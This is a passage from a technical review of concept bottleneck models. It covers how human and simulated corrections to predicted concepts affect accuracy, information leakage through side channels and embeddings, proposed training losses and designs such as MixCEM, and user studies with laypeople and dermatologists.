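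Simulating the corrections makes IntCEM slower to train, although its trained policy chooses concepts up to about twice as fast as CooP, the rule that combines uncertainty, influence and cost. Raising λ_roll from 0.1 to 5 lowered IntCEM's average AUC for bird concepts from 93.4% to 89.6%, compared with 94.5% for the concept embedding model. IntCEM also leaked more information than the older designs. Part of its advantage may come from this extra information, since correcting a concept embedding does not remove it.

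Updating related concepts still helps a model trained this way. When Singhi and colleagues added their network to IntCEM on the bird data, cutting the concept loss from 0.5 to 0.1 took 11 corrections instead of 20. The gain in species accuracy was much smaller, presumably because f had already learned to predict species from partly corrected values.

The effect of corrections also depends on how training weighs different sets of them. In *When Lower Harm Misleads*, Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained concept embedding models to classify breast ultrasound images as benign or malignant. They trained some models to minimise the average task loss over the possible sets of corrections for each image, and others to minimise the loss for the worst set. They gave both kinds of model the same starting predictions so that they could compare only the responses to correction, then tested all 62 ways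 of correcting some but not all of the six groups of concepts.

Training on the worst case reduced the harm from corrections, but reduced their benefits by more. The loss after correction was higher in all 21 comparisons. A model can reduce harm by responding less to every correction, so a builder who selects models only for low harm may choose one that makes little use of expert help.

### Recent comparisons with low-leakage models

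Two recent comparisons suggest that limiting leakage can help more than modelling correlations between concepts. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, the autoregressive and stochastic models were less prone than ordinary ones to getting worse after several corrections, but models with the paper's penalty on extra information did better than both. The penalised models' fixed targets may explain some of that advantage.

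*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* also found that its penalised models responded better to corrections than every other variant it tested. Hard models eventually reached high accuracy, but they started far lower and improved slowly over the first few corrections. This is a serious drawback if an expert will correct only two or three concepts.

Builders can also combine a model of the correlations with simulated corrections. Hoffmann and colleagues add a module for correlated logits to a finished bottleneck model and train the module with random simulated corrections. This is attractive to anyone who already has a trained model, because it does not require retraining the encoder.

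### Why a linear label predictor gained less

Spreading corrections to related concepts assumes that f will predict better when given better concept values. In the knee models that Koh and colleagues tested, corrections helped a linear f less than a three-layer f that was about equally accurate beforehand, and the team could not explain why.

They considered three possible factors. Differences between individual concepts that average concept accuracy hides cannot explain the gap in the independent and sequential models, because changing f leaves their encoders untouched. Giving f true values after it learned from predicted ones cannot fully explain the gap either, since the gap also appeared in independent models, whose f had learned from true values.

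The remaining factor is that a linear f can represent fewer relationships. Lai and colleagues point out that correcting concept j in a linear model changes each class score by (cⱼ − ĉⱼ)wⱼ, where wⱼ is the concept's weight for that class. Correcting the bone spur concept therefore has the same effect whether or not the joint space is narrow.

An invented example shows that this limitation can stay hidden until the last correction. A knee is severe (1) if it has either of two signs, a and b, and mild (0) otherwise. The signs are independent, and each is present in half of all knees. The encoder cannot detect either one, so it always outputs 0.5. The best linear predictor for true values is 0.25 + 0.5a + 0.5b, while a non-linear predictor can compute a + b − ab, which is exactly right. Their typical errors are:

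| Signs corrected | Linear f | Non-linear f |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| One | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0.00 |

When concept predictions are poor, the two label predictors look equally good, and correcting the concepts reveals the difference. If this explains the knee result, a linear f should work well wherever the label is close to a weighted sum of the true concepts. Shin and colleagues used a linear f on the bird data, and its error fell to zero when every concept was corrected, which fits this prediction. One could test the explanation directly by training both kinds of f on the true knee concepts and checking whether their difference in error matches the gap after full correction.

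### Why corrections failed on the skin images

Shin and colleagues' result on SkinCon, the skin disease dataset, is harder to explain. Corrections raised the error of the sequential model and both joint models, regardless of which concepts the oracle corrected first.

Unfamiliar combinations of concepts are unlikely to be the whole cause, because they disappear once all 22 concepts have their true values, yet corrections did not bring the joint model's error below its already low starting level. Missing concepts do not seem to be a sufficient cause either. When the team hid half of the concepts in artificial data, correcting all the others left an error of about 13% instead of zero. This made corrections less effective, but the team did not report that it made them harmful.

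The failures occurred in the models whose f was trained on predicted concept values. This pattern fits the leakage that Shin and colleagues suspect, but it fits equally well with f having adapted to the encoder's particular mistakes, which could make f predict poorly from true values even if nothing leaked.

The team's search over the concept weight λ does not separate these explanations. None of the four values they tried fixed the joint models. Although a higher λ usually reduces leakage, this failure is not clear evidence against leakage, because a very large λ makes joint training resemble sequential training, and the sequential model failed too.

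The annotations could also contribute, because SkinCon's concepts describe individual images, whereas the usual bird concepts describe whole species. When Shin and colleagues used the original bird annotations without the majority vote, correcting concepts at random or by uncertainty did not reduce the error. Correcting the worst predictions first helped initially, but the error began to rise after about ten corrections. So corrections can also fail on birds when concept values vary within a species, even with the same list of concepts.

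The size of the SkinCon effect is also uncertain. The test set has about 485 images, only about 63 of them in the smaller class. The error measure weights both classes equally, so changing the prediction for one image in the smaller class moves the error by about 0.8 percentage points. The team averaged over five training runs, but all five seem to have used the same random split of the images.

A more informative experiment would keep one encoder fixed and train two label predictors on its outputs, one on the probabilities and the other on the same probabilities rounded to 0 or 1. If corrections harmed only the first predictor, the likely cause would be information in the exact probabilities. If they harmed both, a better explanation would be that the predictors had adapted to the encoder's mistakes.

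## Missing concepts: can a leaky model still be corrected?

If the named concepts leave out something the label depends on, an accurate model has to get that information from the image some other way. Researchers disagree about whether people can still safely correct such a model.

### The two arguments

Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. The model's concepts describe the tissue sample, for instance the tumour's grade (how aggressive it looks under a microscope). The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but no concept records that. During training, the model may learn to encode signs of spread in its value for the grade. If a clinician then corrects the grade, the recommendation can change for reasons unrelated to the grade.

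Their argument has five steps:

1. If no label predictor, however flexible, is accurate enough when trained on the true concept values, the concept set is probably incomplete.
2. With an incomplete set, models with hard concepts lose accuracy and models with soft concepts leak.
3. Raising the concept weight λ generally does not prevent this leakage.
4. People cannot properly supervise or safely correct a model that relies on leaked information.
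5. So if nobody can annotate more concepts, the task is not suited to a concept-based model with that dataset.

Espinosa Zarlenga agrees that leakage can make corrections useless, but rejects the fourth step as a general rule. He argues:

1. Real concept sets are usually incomplete. Automatically generated lists do not solve this, since models built on them still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks.
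2. Users are unlikely to accept a large loss of accuracy in return for interpretability.
3. With an incomplete set, a model can be accurate only if f receives information that the true concept values lack.
4. That information does not have to interfere with corrections.

He does not try to rebut the separate concern that leakage may lead models to rely on misleading patterns or fail on unfamiliar data.

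The disagreement comes partly from different definitions of "leakage". In the biopsy example, the extra information is in a concept value, so a correction overwrites it. Espinosa Zarlenga also counts information in a side channel, but a correction normally does not change the side channel's unlabelled values. Parisini and colleagues list side channels as a possible remedy for missing concepts, but warn that f may rely on them so heavily that the model becomes equivalent to an ordinary network.

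### Two conditions for harmless leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. For each concept i, he divides what the model passes to f into a part C̄ᵢ that a correction changes and a remainder Rᵢ that it does not. R is all the remainders together, Ĉ is everything the model passes to f, and the subscript −i means every concept except i.

Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

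Localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

Sufficiency means that the remainder contains all the information about the label that is in the image but not in the true concepts. Localisation means that the part a person can correct contributes as much information about the label as the true concept does.

An earlier example had a species with black wings and a red beak, and a concept set that included only wing colour. Knowing the true wing colour leaves an average of 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the species. A side channel that carried the beak colour would remove all of that uncertainty, so it would meet the sufficiency condition exactly.

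It would not meet the localisation condition, though. The two sides of the formula differ because wing colour carries 0.31 bits about the species on its own but 0.5 bits once the beak colour is known. Yet a model with this side channel could make perfect use of a corrected wing value. Espinosa Zarlenga describes benign leakage as necessary for a model to be both accurate and correctable, but this example suggests that the localisation formula is too strict to be necessary when a concept's importance depends on one that is missing.

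He does not describe the conditions as a guarantee. They concern the information f receives, but the effect of a correction also depends on how f uses that information.

### Training on fully corrected concepts

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds another term to joint training:

L = L_Y + λ L_C + λ_int L_int

L_int is the task loss computed with every predicted concept replaced by its true value. Any side-channel values still come from the encoder, so L_int also trains the encoder to put useful information in the side channel. Computing L_int takes one more pass through f for each training example, and it added about 10% to the training time of a concept embedding model.

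The link to sufficiency takes a few lines to prove. After full correction, f receives the true concepts C and the remainder R. If f makes the best possible use of them, its average cross-entropy is

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

The first term on the right depends only on the data, so the encoder can lower the loss only by increasing I(Y; R | C), which must be large for sufficiency. The proof assumes that f is flexible enough and that a correction separates cleanly into the true concept and an untouched remainder.

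It therefore assumes something close to localisation and does not show that training will produce it. Espinosa Zarlenga argues for localisation on the grounds that neural networks tend to learn simple solutions. Since L_int supplies f with the true wing colour, using that value is simpler than having the encoder represent wing colour again in the side channel.

He tested this idea on an ordinary network with no concept loss. During training, he wrote true concept values into 22 of its neurons and applied L_int. Corrections then improved the network's accuracy, and the neurons predicted their assigned concepts with an average AUC of 80.8%. This supports the idea that L_int helps localise concepts, although models trained directly on the concepts reach AUCs of about 94%.

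In an ordinary bottleneck model with one number per concept, correcting every concept replaces the whole bottleneck, so L_int cannot increase sufficiency. It only trains f on true concept values as well as predicted ones. This is similar to independent training, which Espinosa Zarlenga describes as the limit of a very large λ_int.

### The test with 22 bird concepts

For his main test, Espinosa Zarlenga randomly kept seven of the 28 groups of bird concepts, which left 22 of the usual 112 concepts. He compared an independent model with a model that had 500 side-channel values and a λ_int of 5. Before any corrections, the side-channel model identified the species correctly 73.3% of the time, and the independent model 47.6%. Their average concept AUCs were almost the same, at 93.7% and 93.9%.

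The side-channel model also had a clearly larger area under the intervention curve. After several corrections, it was more accurate than the independent model was with all 22 concepts corrected, so it was combining the corrected values with other information. Without L_int, corrections did not improve a model with the same large side channel.

This is good evidence that leakage does not always prevent useful corrections. The test was favourable, however, because an oracle supplied species-wide annotations and corrected whole groups at a time.

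Joint logit models trained in the usual way also failed to benefit from corrections on the 22-concept task. With a λ_int of 10, and logits of 5 for "present" and −5 for "absent", their accuracy rose as the oracle corrected more concepts. When Espinosa Zarlenga used all 112 concepts, joint logit models benefited from corrections even without L_int, though less than independent models did. Missing concepts therefore seem to have contributed to the original failure.

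But L_int does not preserve the leaked information in a logit model. Each correction overwrites a logit and whatever else it carried, so a fully corrected model cannot do better than the true concepts allow. The problem also appeared in a test on animal photographs with only nine of 85 concepts. Joint models with probabilities and L_int started out more accurate than independent models, but lost accuracy as the oracle corrected concepts. Parisini and colleagues' concern still applies to such models, because they store the extra information in the same values that people correct.

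Models that keep the extra information after a correction did better. With L_int, side-channel and concept embedding models responded well to corrections on the animal photographs, small everyday photographs with automatically generated concepts, and the bird data with all 312 attributes. Espinosa Zarlenga also tested a dataset with 717 kinds of scene and only about 20 images of each. He tried dropout there, randomly switching off 75% of the side-channel values during training to stop the side channel from memorising the training images.

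### How much the model relies on its side channel

Espinosa Zarlenga then asked whether the side-channel model used the concepts the same way as the independent one. Both had linear label predictors, so he compared the five largest weights for each species.

| Comparison with an independent model | Average number of the top five in common |
|---|---|
| Another independent model, trained from a different random start | 4.45 |
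| Side-channel model with L_int | 4.31 |
| Side-channel model without L_int | 2.01 |

The overlap with L_int is striking because the side-channel model could use 522 values, while the independent model could use only 22. He concludes that if the independent model counts as interpretable, it is hard to see why the side-channel model should not.

However, the test covers only the largest weights, and many small side-channel weights can together have more influence than five large concept weights. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, so most of the side-channel model's 26-percentage-point advantage probably came from information outside the concepts. Someone who read only the 22 concept values would miss the reason for many of the side-channel model's correct answers.

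Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure this reliance directly. They treat a wide range of designs, including concept embedding models, as one concept encoder, one side-channel encoder and one label predictor:

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) p(z | x) p(y | c, z)

The sum is over all possible values of the concepts c and the side channel z. To disable the side channel, they replace p(z | x) with a distribution p(z) that is the same for every input. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs for which the model gives the same answer with and without this replacement.

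Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on adding two handwritten digits, where the concepts fully determined the sum and the side channel was unnecessary. Debot and Marra point out that a model can respond well to corrections and still get much of its information from the side channel. Intervention curves therefore cannot show whether people can follow the model's reasoning.

They also penalised the difference between predictions with and without the side channel, which made models respond better to corrections. When they trained linear predictors to recognise young faces in celebrity photographs, the penalty moved much of the weight from the side channel to concepts such as grey hair, while accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%. When the concepts left out more information, or f was too simple to combine them, relying less on the side channel reduced accuracy more.

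Another way to limit reliance on the side channel is to keep it small. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) found that some methods worked best on the CIFAR-100 photographs with about two side-channel values and got worse with more. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* instead uses dropout, which slows the learning of the side channel's weights and so makes f rely more on the concepts. With a low dropout rate of 10%, models still fell below the paper's threshold for reliance on concepts once about 40% of the concepts were missing.

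Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared two side-channel sizes with and without L_int. Without L_int, corrections improved the accuracy of a model with 20 side-channel values but barely changed that of a model with 500. With L_int, corrections helped at both sizes by similar amounts. Concept accuracy was similar in all four cases, so the difference came from how much f used the corrected concepts.

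Their design also updates the side channel when someone corrects a concept. It extends the stochastic model from the previous section by estimating how the side-channel values vary together with the concept logits. On the 22-concept bird task, its species accuracy before any corrections was 68.2%, compared with 47.9% for a hard model. With every concept corrected, its accuracy exceeded 90%, while a linear predictor that received only the true concepts reached 84.9%. The update works only if the model learns a substantial correlation between the concepts and the side channel for individual images, and Marcou and colleagues warn that this correlation may be weak.

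### A counterexample to the two conditions

Verghese and colleagues prove that a model can meet the localisation condition exactly, and come as close as desired to sufficiency, while a true correction still increases the task loss by an arbitrarily large amount. Their team includes people from both sides of the dispute, Espinosa Zarlenga and one of Parisini's co-authors.

Their example has one known concept C and one missing concept U, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label is Y = C + bU, where b is greater than 1. The encoder gets C wrong with a small probability p. The side channel contains Z rather than U itself. Z is 1 if the predicted concept differs from U and 0 if they match.

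The label predictor can work out U by comparing Z with the predicted concept. This works even when the predicted concept is wrong, because the encoder used the same wrong value to compute Z. But if someone corrects the concept and leaves Z alone, the comparison gives the wrong value for U. With b = 10 and both true concepts equal to 1, the results are:

| Situation | Concept value | Z | U worked out by f | Predicted label | True label |
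|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder is right | 1 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| Encoder is wrong | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| After correcting the wrong value | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 11 |

The correction increases the error from 1 to 10, and the squared error from 1 to 100. If the encoder is wrong 1% of the time, the average squared error over all cases rises from 0.01 to 1. If it is wrong with probability p, the average rises from p to b²p, so the harm grows without limit as b increases.

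Both sides of the localisation formula equal 1 bit in this example. Sufficiency falls short only by the entropy of the encoder's mistakes, which is about 0.08 bits when p is 1% and approaches zero as p does.

The result shows that the two conditions do not make corrections safe, but it matters less for task accuracy. In this example, correction can increase the squared loss without limit by making errors larger, but the predicted label is wrong in the same 1% of cases before and after.

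L_int would also discourage the encoder in the proof, which has an average loss of b²p after correction, whereas an encoder that put U itself in the side channel would have no loss. The theorem therefore shows that the conditions are not a guarantee, but it does not show that training with L_int fails. An update based on correlations, like Marcou and colleagues' method, would not fix the example, because the predicted concept and Z are statistically independent.

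### When only some concepts are corrected

A more practical weakness of L_int is that it doesn't train f on the mixtures of corrected and uncorrected concepts that arise when a person corrects two or three of them. L_int trains f on fully corrected concepts, and the usual task loss trains f on uncorrected ones, so using both still leaves out these mixtures.

Verghese and colleagues first tested this on artificial data with five annotated concepts and two to 15 missing ones. They trained 10,500 side-channel models, varying the loss weights and how much influence the missing concepts had. With neither L_int nor their own added loss, 84% of correction orders raised the average task loss above its starting level at some point. L_int made full correction beneficial on average but did not remove the harm from partial corrections.

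When the missing concepts had more influence on the label, full correction did more harm and more correction orders were harmful. The largest harm from a partial correction did not change noticeably.

They then built 80 sets of 50 bird concepts. To measure how incomplete each set was, they trained a linear predictor on the true concept values and divided its loss by that of a predictor that used only how common each species was. The scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.86, with higher scores for less complete sets.

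Harm increased with this score on all three measures. For each standard deviation increase in incompleteness, harm from full correction was 0.13 standard deviations higher, the largest partial harm 0.08 higher and the share of harmful orders 0.19 higher. These associations are statistically clear but fairly weak. One plausible reason is that f relies more on the side channel when more concepts are missing. Correcting a concept without changing the side channel then gives f a combination it rarely received in training.

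To reduce harm along the way, Verghese and colleagues add a monotonic loss:

L_mono = average of max(0, loss with S and i corrected − loss with S corrected)

Here S is a random set of concepts that the oracle has already corrected, and i is the next concept it corrects. The penalty is zero if correcting i lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged. For each batch of training examples, the method draws five such correction steps, choosing the size of S at random.

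L_mono changes the side channel and f but not the concept predictions. If it could change those predictions too, the encoder could reduce the penalty by distorting them. In the artificial tests, concept error rose when L_mono was allowed to change the predictions.

On the bird data, full correction raised the average loss by 0.0198 in models with neither term and lowered it by 0.0019 in models with L_int. But with L_int alone, 91.2% of the sampled correction orders passed through a harmful state. Adding L_mono reduced that share to 51.4% and the average of the largest partial harm from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Task accuracy was about 78% in all three cases. Concept prediction error was 0.141 with neither term, 0.156 with L_int and 0.146 with both.

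Almost any rise in loss counted as harmful, so the 91.2% is less alarming than it sounds. A rise of 0.0054 is equivalent to lowering the probability of the right species from 60% to about 59.7%. Full correction with L_int had an even smaller benefit, equivalent to raising that probability from 60% to 60.1%. Correcting all 50 concepts therefore made almost no difference to these models.

This is far from the large gains in Espinosa Zarlenga's 22-concept test. Verghese and colleagues used a λ_int of 1 instead of 5, a powerful pretrained image encoder, and noisy annotations of individual photographs instead of species-wide ones. Any of these could explain the difference. Their results show that some partial corrections can be unsafe even with L_int, but they don't show that users would often see serious harm.

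With L_mono, about half of the correction orders remained harmful by the strict definition. Training uses random orders, whereas a person or a selection rule would favour certain concepts. Random sets of corrections can also include combinations that would never occur in practice, and a few samples per batch may miss important combinations. A label predictor that ignored the concepts would also have an L_mono of zero. Lai and colleagues found with breast ultrasound images that low harm can come with little benefit, so builders need to measure both.

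### When corrections select extra information

A rising intervention curve can also be misleading for concept embedding models because of alignment leakage. This happens when simulated corrections during training lead the encoder to put more information about the label in the vector that matches the concept's true value.

Parisini and colleagues measure it by calculating how much information the "present" vectors carry about the label, as a fraction of the label's entropy. They do this separately for images with the concept and images without it, then subtract the second figure from the first. They do the reverse for the "absent" vectors and add the two differences. The score can range from −2 to 2, and a positive score means that the vectors are more informative overall when they match the image.

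Alignment leakage also makes mistaken corrections more harmful. If a bird has black wings and only its "present" vector identifies the species, wrongly marking the wings as not black would both supply the wrong wing colour and remove the information about the species.

Parisini and colleagues suggest that this kind of leakage may help explain why concept embedding models respond well to corrections if they were trained with simulated ones, but only mildly otherwise. They found this leakage on only two of the five datasets they tested, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

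L_int could encourage the same behaviour, because it uses only the vectors that match the truth. We cannot tell from Espinosa Zarlenga's intervention curves for concept embedding models whether the models are doing this or making better use of the concepts themselves. His side-channel models do not have this problem, because a correction leaves their side-channel values unchanged.

Raising λ does not remove leakage from the vectors either. In Parisini and colleagues' tests, a higher λ reduced leakage in the predicted concept probabilities, but each vector contained more information about other concepts.

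### Corrections on unfamiliar images

Leaky models have a further problem when test images differ from the training images. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* studied this by adding random black and white specks to photographs. People can often still recognise the concepts in these images, so their corrections should be especially useful.

Once an oracle had corrected every concept in an ordinary bottleneck model, f received the same 0s and 1s for a noisy photograph as for a clean one, so accuracy was the same for both. A concept embedding model remained much less accurate on the noisy photographs even after full correction. Its vectors still came from the noisy image, and the extra information in them no longer resembled what f had learned to use. The paper calls this leakage poisoning. Side-channel models can fail in the same way, because correcting the concepts also leaves their side-channel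 values unchanged.

The paper proposes a minimum standard for such cases. After someone corrects a set of concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best predictor that uses only the true values of those concepts, without the image.

Its remedy is the Mixture of Concept Embeddings Model, or MixCEM. For each concept, the model learns a fixed "present" vector and a fixed "absent" vector that are the same for every image. It then adds a remainder computed from the image, but reduces the remainder when the concept prediction is uncertain:

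vector = fixed vector + (1 − H(p̂)) × remainder

Here p̂ is the predicted probability of the concept and H is its entropy in bits. The model keeps about 71% of the remainder when p̂ is 0.95, but only about 3% when p̂ is 0.6. The encoder was less certain on noisy photographs, so this rule removes more of the leaked information when that information is less reliable.

Three parts of the training support this design. An added loss trains f to predict the label from the fixed vectors alone, using the true concept values, so it resembles L_int with all leakage removed. The method also drops remainders at random, which trains f to predict without them, and simulates corrections for 25% of concepts. After training, a calibration step adjusts the predicted probabilities to better reflect the model's uncertainty.

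With 22 bird concepts, MixCEM identified the species correctly in 74.5% of clean photographs, compared with 74.4% for the concept embedding model and 56.5% for an ordinary joint model with probabilities. MixCEM's concept AUC was about two percentage points lower than the concept embedding model's.

The advantage was larger on noisy images. With specks on 5% of the pixels and before any corrections, MixCEM identified 29.7% of species, while the concept embedding model identified 24.1%. On noisy animal photographs with nine concepts, MixCEM's accuracy after corrections was up to about 48% higher than the concept embedding model's. MixCEM also did better with blurred and low-resolution images, and with birds pasted onto misleading backgrounds when concepts were missing.

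The model usually met the minimum standard, but fell short on the small everyday photographs with automatically generated concepts and on part of the curve for celebrity faces. The paper attributes these failures to noisy concept labels. The design also depends on the encoder being less certain about unfamiliar images. If images from a new type of scanner caused the encoder to make confident mistakes, the model would keep most of the unreliable information.

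The evidence that corrections can help leaky models comes mostly from photographs of birds, animals, faces and scenes. It gives the builders of a biopsy model reason to think that corrections could still help when the concepts leave out information about the cancer's spread. The builders would have to keep that information out of the values clinicians overwrite, and train f on corrected concepts. But Parisini and colleagues' objection about supervision still applies, because a clinician looking at the unlabelled values could not tell whether they reflected signs of spread or a peculiarity of the hospital's scanner.

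## Corrections by people who can be wrong

The clinician who corrects a biopsy model could also misjudge the tumour's grade. Almost all the results so far come from tests with an oracle, but people misread images, rarely have time to check every concept, and sometimes change values that the encoder had predicted correctly.

### When a more accurate judge still adds errors

Suppose an encoder predicts 90% of concept values correctly and a person judges 95% correctly. If the person replaces all of 100 predictions, errors fall from ten to five, half the improvement an oracle would give. If their mistakes are independent, the person fixes 9.5 of the encoder's ten errors on average but also breaks 4.5 of its 90 right values.

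The person can do better by editing only the doubtful values. Say the encoder is confident about 80 of the 100 values and gets 78 of them right, but is unsure about the other 20 and gets only 12 right. The last column of the table assumes that each case has ten concepts, two of them doubtful, and that all errors are independent.

| Who replaces what | Answers needed | Errors left per 100 values | Cases with all ten concepts right |
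|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 10 | 29% |
| Person, every value | 100 | 5 | 60% |
| Person, doubtful values only | 20 | 3 | 74% |
| Oracle, doubtful values only | 20 | 2 | 82% |
| Oracle, every value | 100 | 0 | 100% |

More corrections from an oracle always mean fewer concept errors, but if this person replaced the 80 confident values, the errors among them would rise from two to four. A replacement reduces errors on average only if the person is more likely than the encoder to be right about that value.

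People may also be less accurate on the same values as the encoder. If a person gets 16 of the 20 doubtful values and 79 of the 80 easy ones right, their overall accuracy is still 95%. Editing only the doubtful values then leaves six errors, compared with five from editing all 100, but takes a fifth of the work.

Overwriting a value also treats the person's answer as certain. If the errors are independent, an answer that is right 95% of the time should change the odds by a factor of 19. Suppose the encoder gives "bone spur" a calibrated probability of 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1, and the person sees no spur. The odds fall to 99 to 19, so a spur is still 84% likely, but an ordinary correction sets the value to 0.

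### Simulated correctors who make mistakes

*Measuring What Matters* tests imperfect correctors on pictures of cartoon robots. The task is to tell two types of robot apart by features such as head shape and whether the robot has knees. The researchers wrote the rule that determines the type, so they know which concepts matter. They compared perfect answers with answers from a simulated expert, who is right 80% of the time on every concept, and from a language model that looks at the picture.

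The table shows the percentage of robots classified correctly when the bottleneck contains the seven concepts in the rule. The probabilistic model represents each concept as a distribution over vectors rather than as a single number.

| Model and corrector | No corrections | At most one | At most three | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, perfect | 84.5 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 92.0 |
| Standard, simulated expert | 84.5 | 88.6 | 86.6 | 86.0 |
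| Standard, language model | 84.5 | 83.9 | 83.5 | 83.6 |
| Probabilistic, perfect | 86.8 | 87.2 | 88.2 | 90.2 |
| Probabilistic, simulated expert | 86.8 | 85.4 | 82.9 | 84.3 |

The expert's first correction helped the standard model, but further corrections undid more than half of the gain. This is probably because the corrections start with the concepts most likely to change the label. The encoder detects knees no better than chance, so an answer that is right 80% of the time is a large improvement. Later corrections probably replace values that the encoder already predicted well. An ordinary network reached 88% on this task. The bottleneck model matched that after one expert correction but not after three.

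The language model was also right about 80% of the time overall, but across two sets of concepts it gave the standard model only 11% of the gain from perfect answers, compared with 42% for the expert. The language model's errors were concentrated on knees, where it too was at chance. When the researchers swapped the two correctors' answers on knees alone, their gains swapped as well. A corrector's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how useful their corrections will be. It matters more how accurate they are on the concepts that the encoder gets wrong and the label depends on.

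The probabilistic model barely responded even to one perfect correction. A correction replaces the vector computed from the image with a learned "present" or "absent" vector. Training matches these two vectors to the encoder's outputs. Since the encoder cannot recognise knees, its outputs are similar whether or not knees are present, and the two learned vectors end up nearly identical. Correcting the knees therefore removes information about the image and adds almost none.

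Corrections can lower a model's accuracy even when the corrector is right. When CLIP, a vision-language model, had labelled the training concepts, a single perfect correction lowered the standard model's accuracy from 71.9% to 60.8%. Replacing the predicted probabilities with the model's own yes/no answers lowered accuracy by a similar amount. That points to leakage, since no answer had changed. Builders can run the same check before they ask anyone to correct a model.

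A second benchmark measures how much work people save when a model checks completed Sudoku grids and leaves the uncertain ones to them. The 27 concepts record whether each row, column and block is valid. The saving is the share of grids the model settles minus the average share of concepts that people verify. On blurry images, verifying up to three concepts on each uncertain grid raised the standard model's saving from 58.8% to 66.6%. Verifying all 27 let the model settle many more grids, but the saving stayed at 66.6% because people had more to verify.

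### A study of people making decisions

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested whether these models help real people. They analysed results from 705 participants recruited online. Of these, 363 judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and 342 judged which of two sparrow species a photograph showed.

Each bottleneck model had six concepts and a linear label predictor, and used independent training. The email concepts included "time pressure" and "reply request", and the bird concepts included "striped chest" and "white throat". Participants classified ten items without learning whether their answers were right. For everyone who saw the model's predictions, eight of the ten were correct.

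Bogani and colleagues assigned participants to four conditions. Some had no support, some saw only the model's label, some also saw which concepts it had detected, and some could switch a concept on or off and see whether the label changed. The table shows how often the participants' final answers were right.

| Task | No support | Label only | Label and concepts | Editable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
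| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Birds | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

All three kinds of support improved decisions about emails, and they didn't differ significantly from one another. For birds, only the two kinds that showed concepts were significantly better than no support, and neither was significantly better than the label alone. Seeing concepts helped people resist wrong predictions about emails. When the model was wrong, participants who saw concepts they couldn't edit were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label.

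Participants with editable concepts used them selectively:

| Behaviour | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a concept the model had wrong | 22% | 33% |
| Changed a concept the model had right | 9% | 5% |
| Odds ratio, right against wrong | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Participants who never changed a concept | 36% | 35% |
| Decisions correct on items with a change | 82% | 88% |
| Decisions correct on items without one | 83% | 79% |

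The odds ratio of 0.19 means that the odds of changing a concept were about a fifth as high when the model's value was correct as when it was wrong, after allowing for differences between participants, emails and concepts. But correct values are much more common than wrong ones. If one of the six values is wrong, the rates in the table imply that about two-thirds of the changes to email concepts and over 40% of the changes to bird concepts altered a correct value.

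Not all of those changes were mistakes. The instructions invited participants to explore how the label would change, and a second click restored the original value. Some of the "right" email values are also debatable, because language models produced the dataset's annotations. When two of the researchers labelled the study's items themselves, they initially agreed on 90% of the bird concepts but only 74% of the email concepts.

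Changing concepts was associated with better decisions on birds but not on emails. Bogani and colleagues suggest that corrections help when people find the task hard and the concepts easy to see. The tasks also differed in how much correct concepts could improve the label predictor, which may matter as much. Replacing predicted concept values with true ones raised its accuracy from 81.4% to 100% on birds, but only from 92.3% to 93% on the test emails, so even perfect corrections could have done little for the email model. Because the tasks differed in all these ways at once, the results cannot be attributed to any one difference.

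The bird result also shows how far people can fall short of an oracle. Participants' decisions were right only 83% of the time, even though they could have corrected every concept and the researchers had chosen photographs that showed all the relevant body parts.

Leaving out the participants who never changed a concept raises that figure to 86%, a barely significant improvement over the label alone. People who chose to change concepts may have been more motivated, although the same exclusion made no comparable difference on emails. Photographs that the model got right contributed more to the overall rise than those it got wrong, because there were four times as many of them, although accuracy on them rose only from 89% to 91%. Bogani and colleagues instead attribute the rise mainly to the photographs that the model got wrong, where accuracy rose from 60% to 65%.

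Editable concepts made participants more confident about birds than they were with no support, but had no clear effect on confidence about emails. Overall trust in the model did not differ significantly between conditions. In both tasks, however, participants who had changed concepts were less inclined than those who saw only the label to agree that the model could outperform a novice.

### Few studies with clinicians

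Very few studies have let clinicians correct a bottleneck model themselves. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) ran one with 12 doctors, consultants and trainees who had expertise in dermatology. Each diagnosed ten skin images with help from a model that classified seven of them correctly. The model used 22 concepts from SkinCon, the dataset on which Shin and colleagues found that even an oracle's corrections could do harm.

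Seven of the 12 participants made 93 changes in total, using sliders that ran from 0 to 1. Furby and colleagues counted 48 of these as attempts to correct an error, because the participant moved the concept's slider only once, to nearly 0 or 1. The other 45 were smaller or repeated adjustments, which suggest doubt or curiosity about how the model would respond. Only 14 of the 93 changes altered the model's predicted label.

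They also had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play blackjack with a model that recommended moves. Of the 52 who could change concepts, 23 did so, and they made about two-thirds of their changes when using a deliberately less accurate model. Across the two studies, seeing concepts brought people's choices closer to the model's but did not significantly improve their accuracy. With 13 players in each group, the blackjack study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The dermatology study had no group working without the model, so it cannot show whether the model helped.

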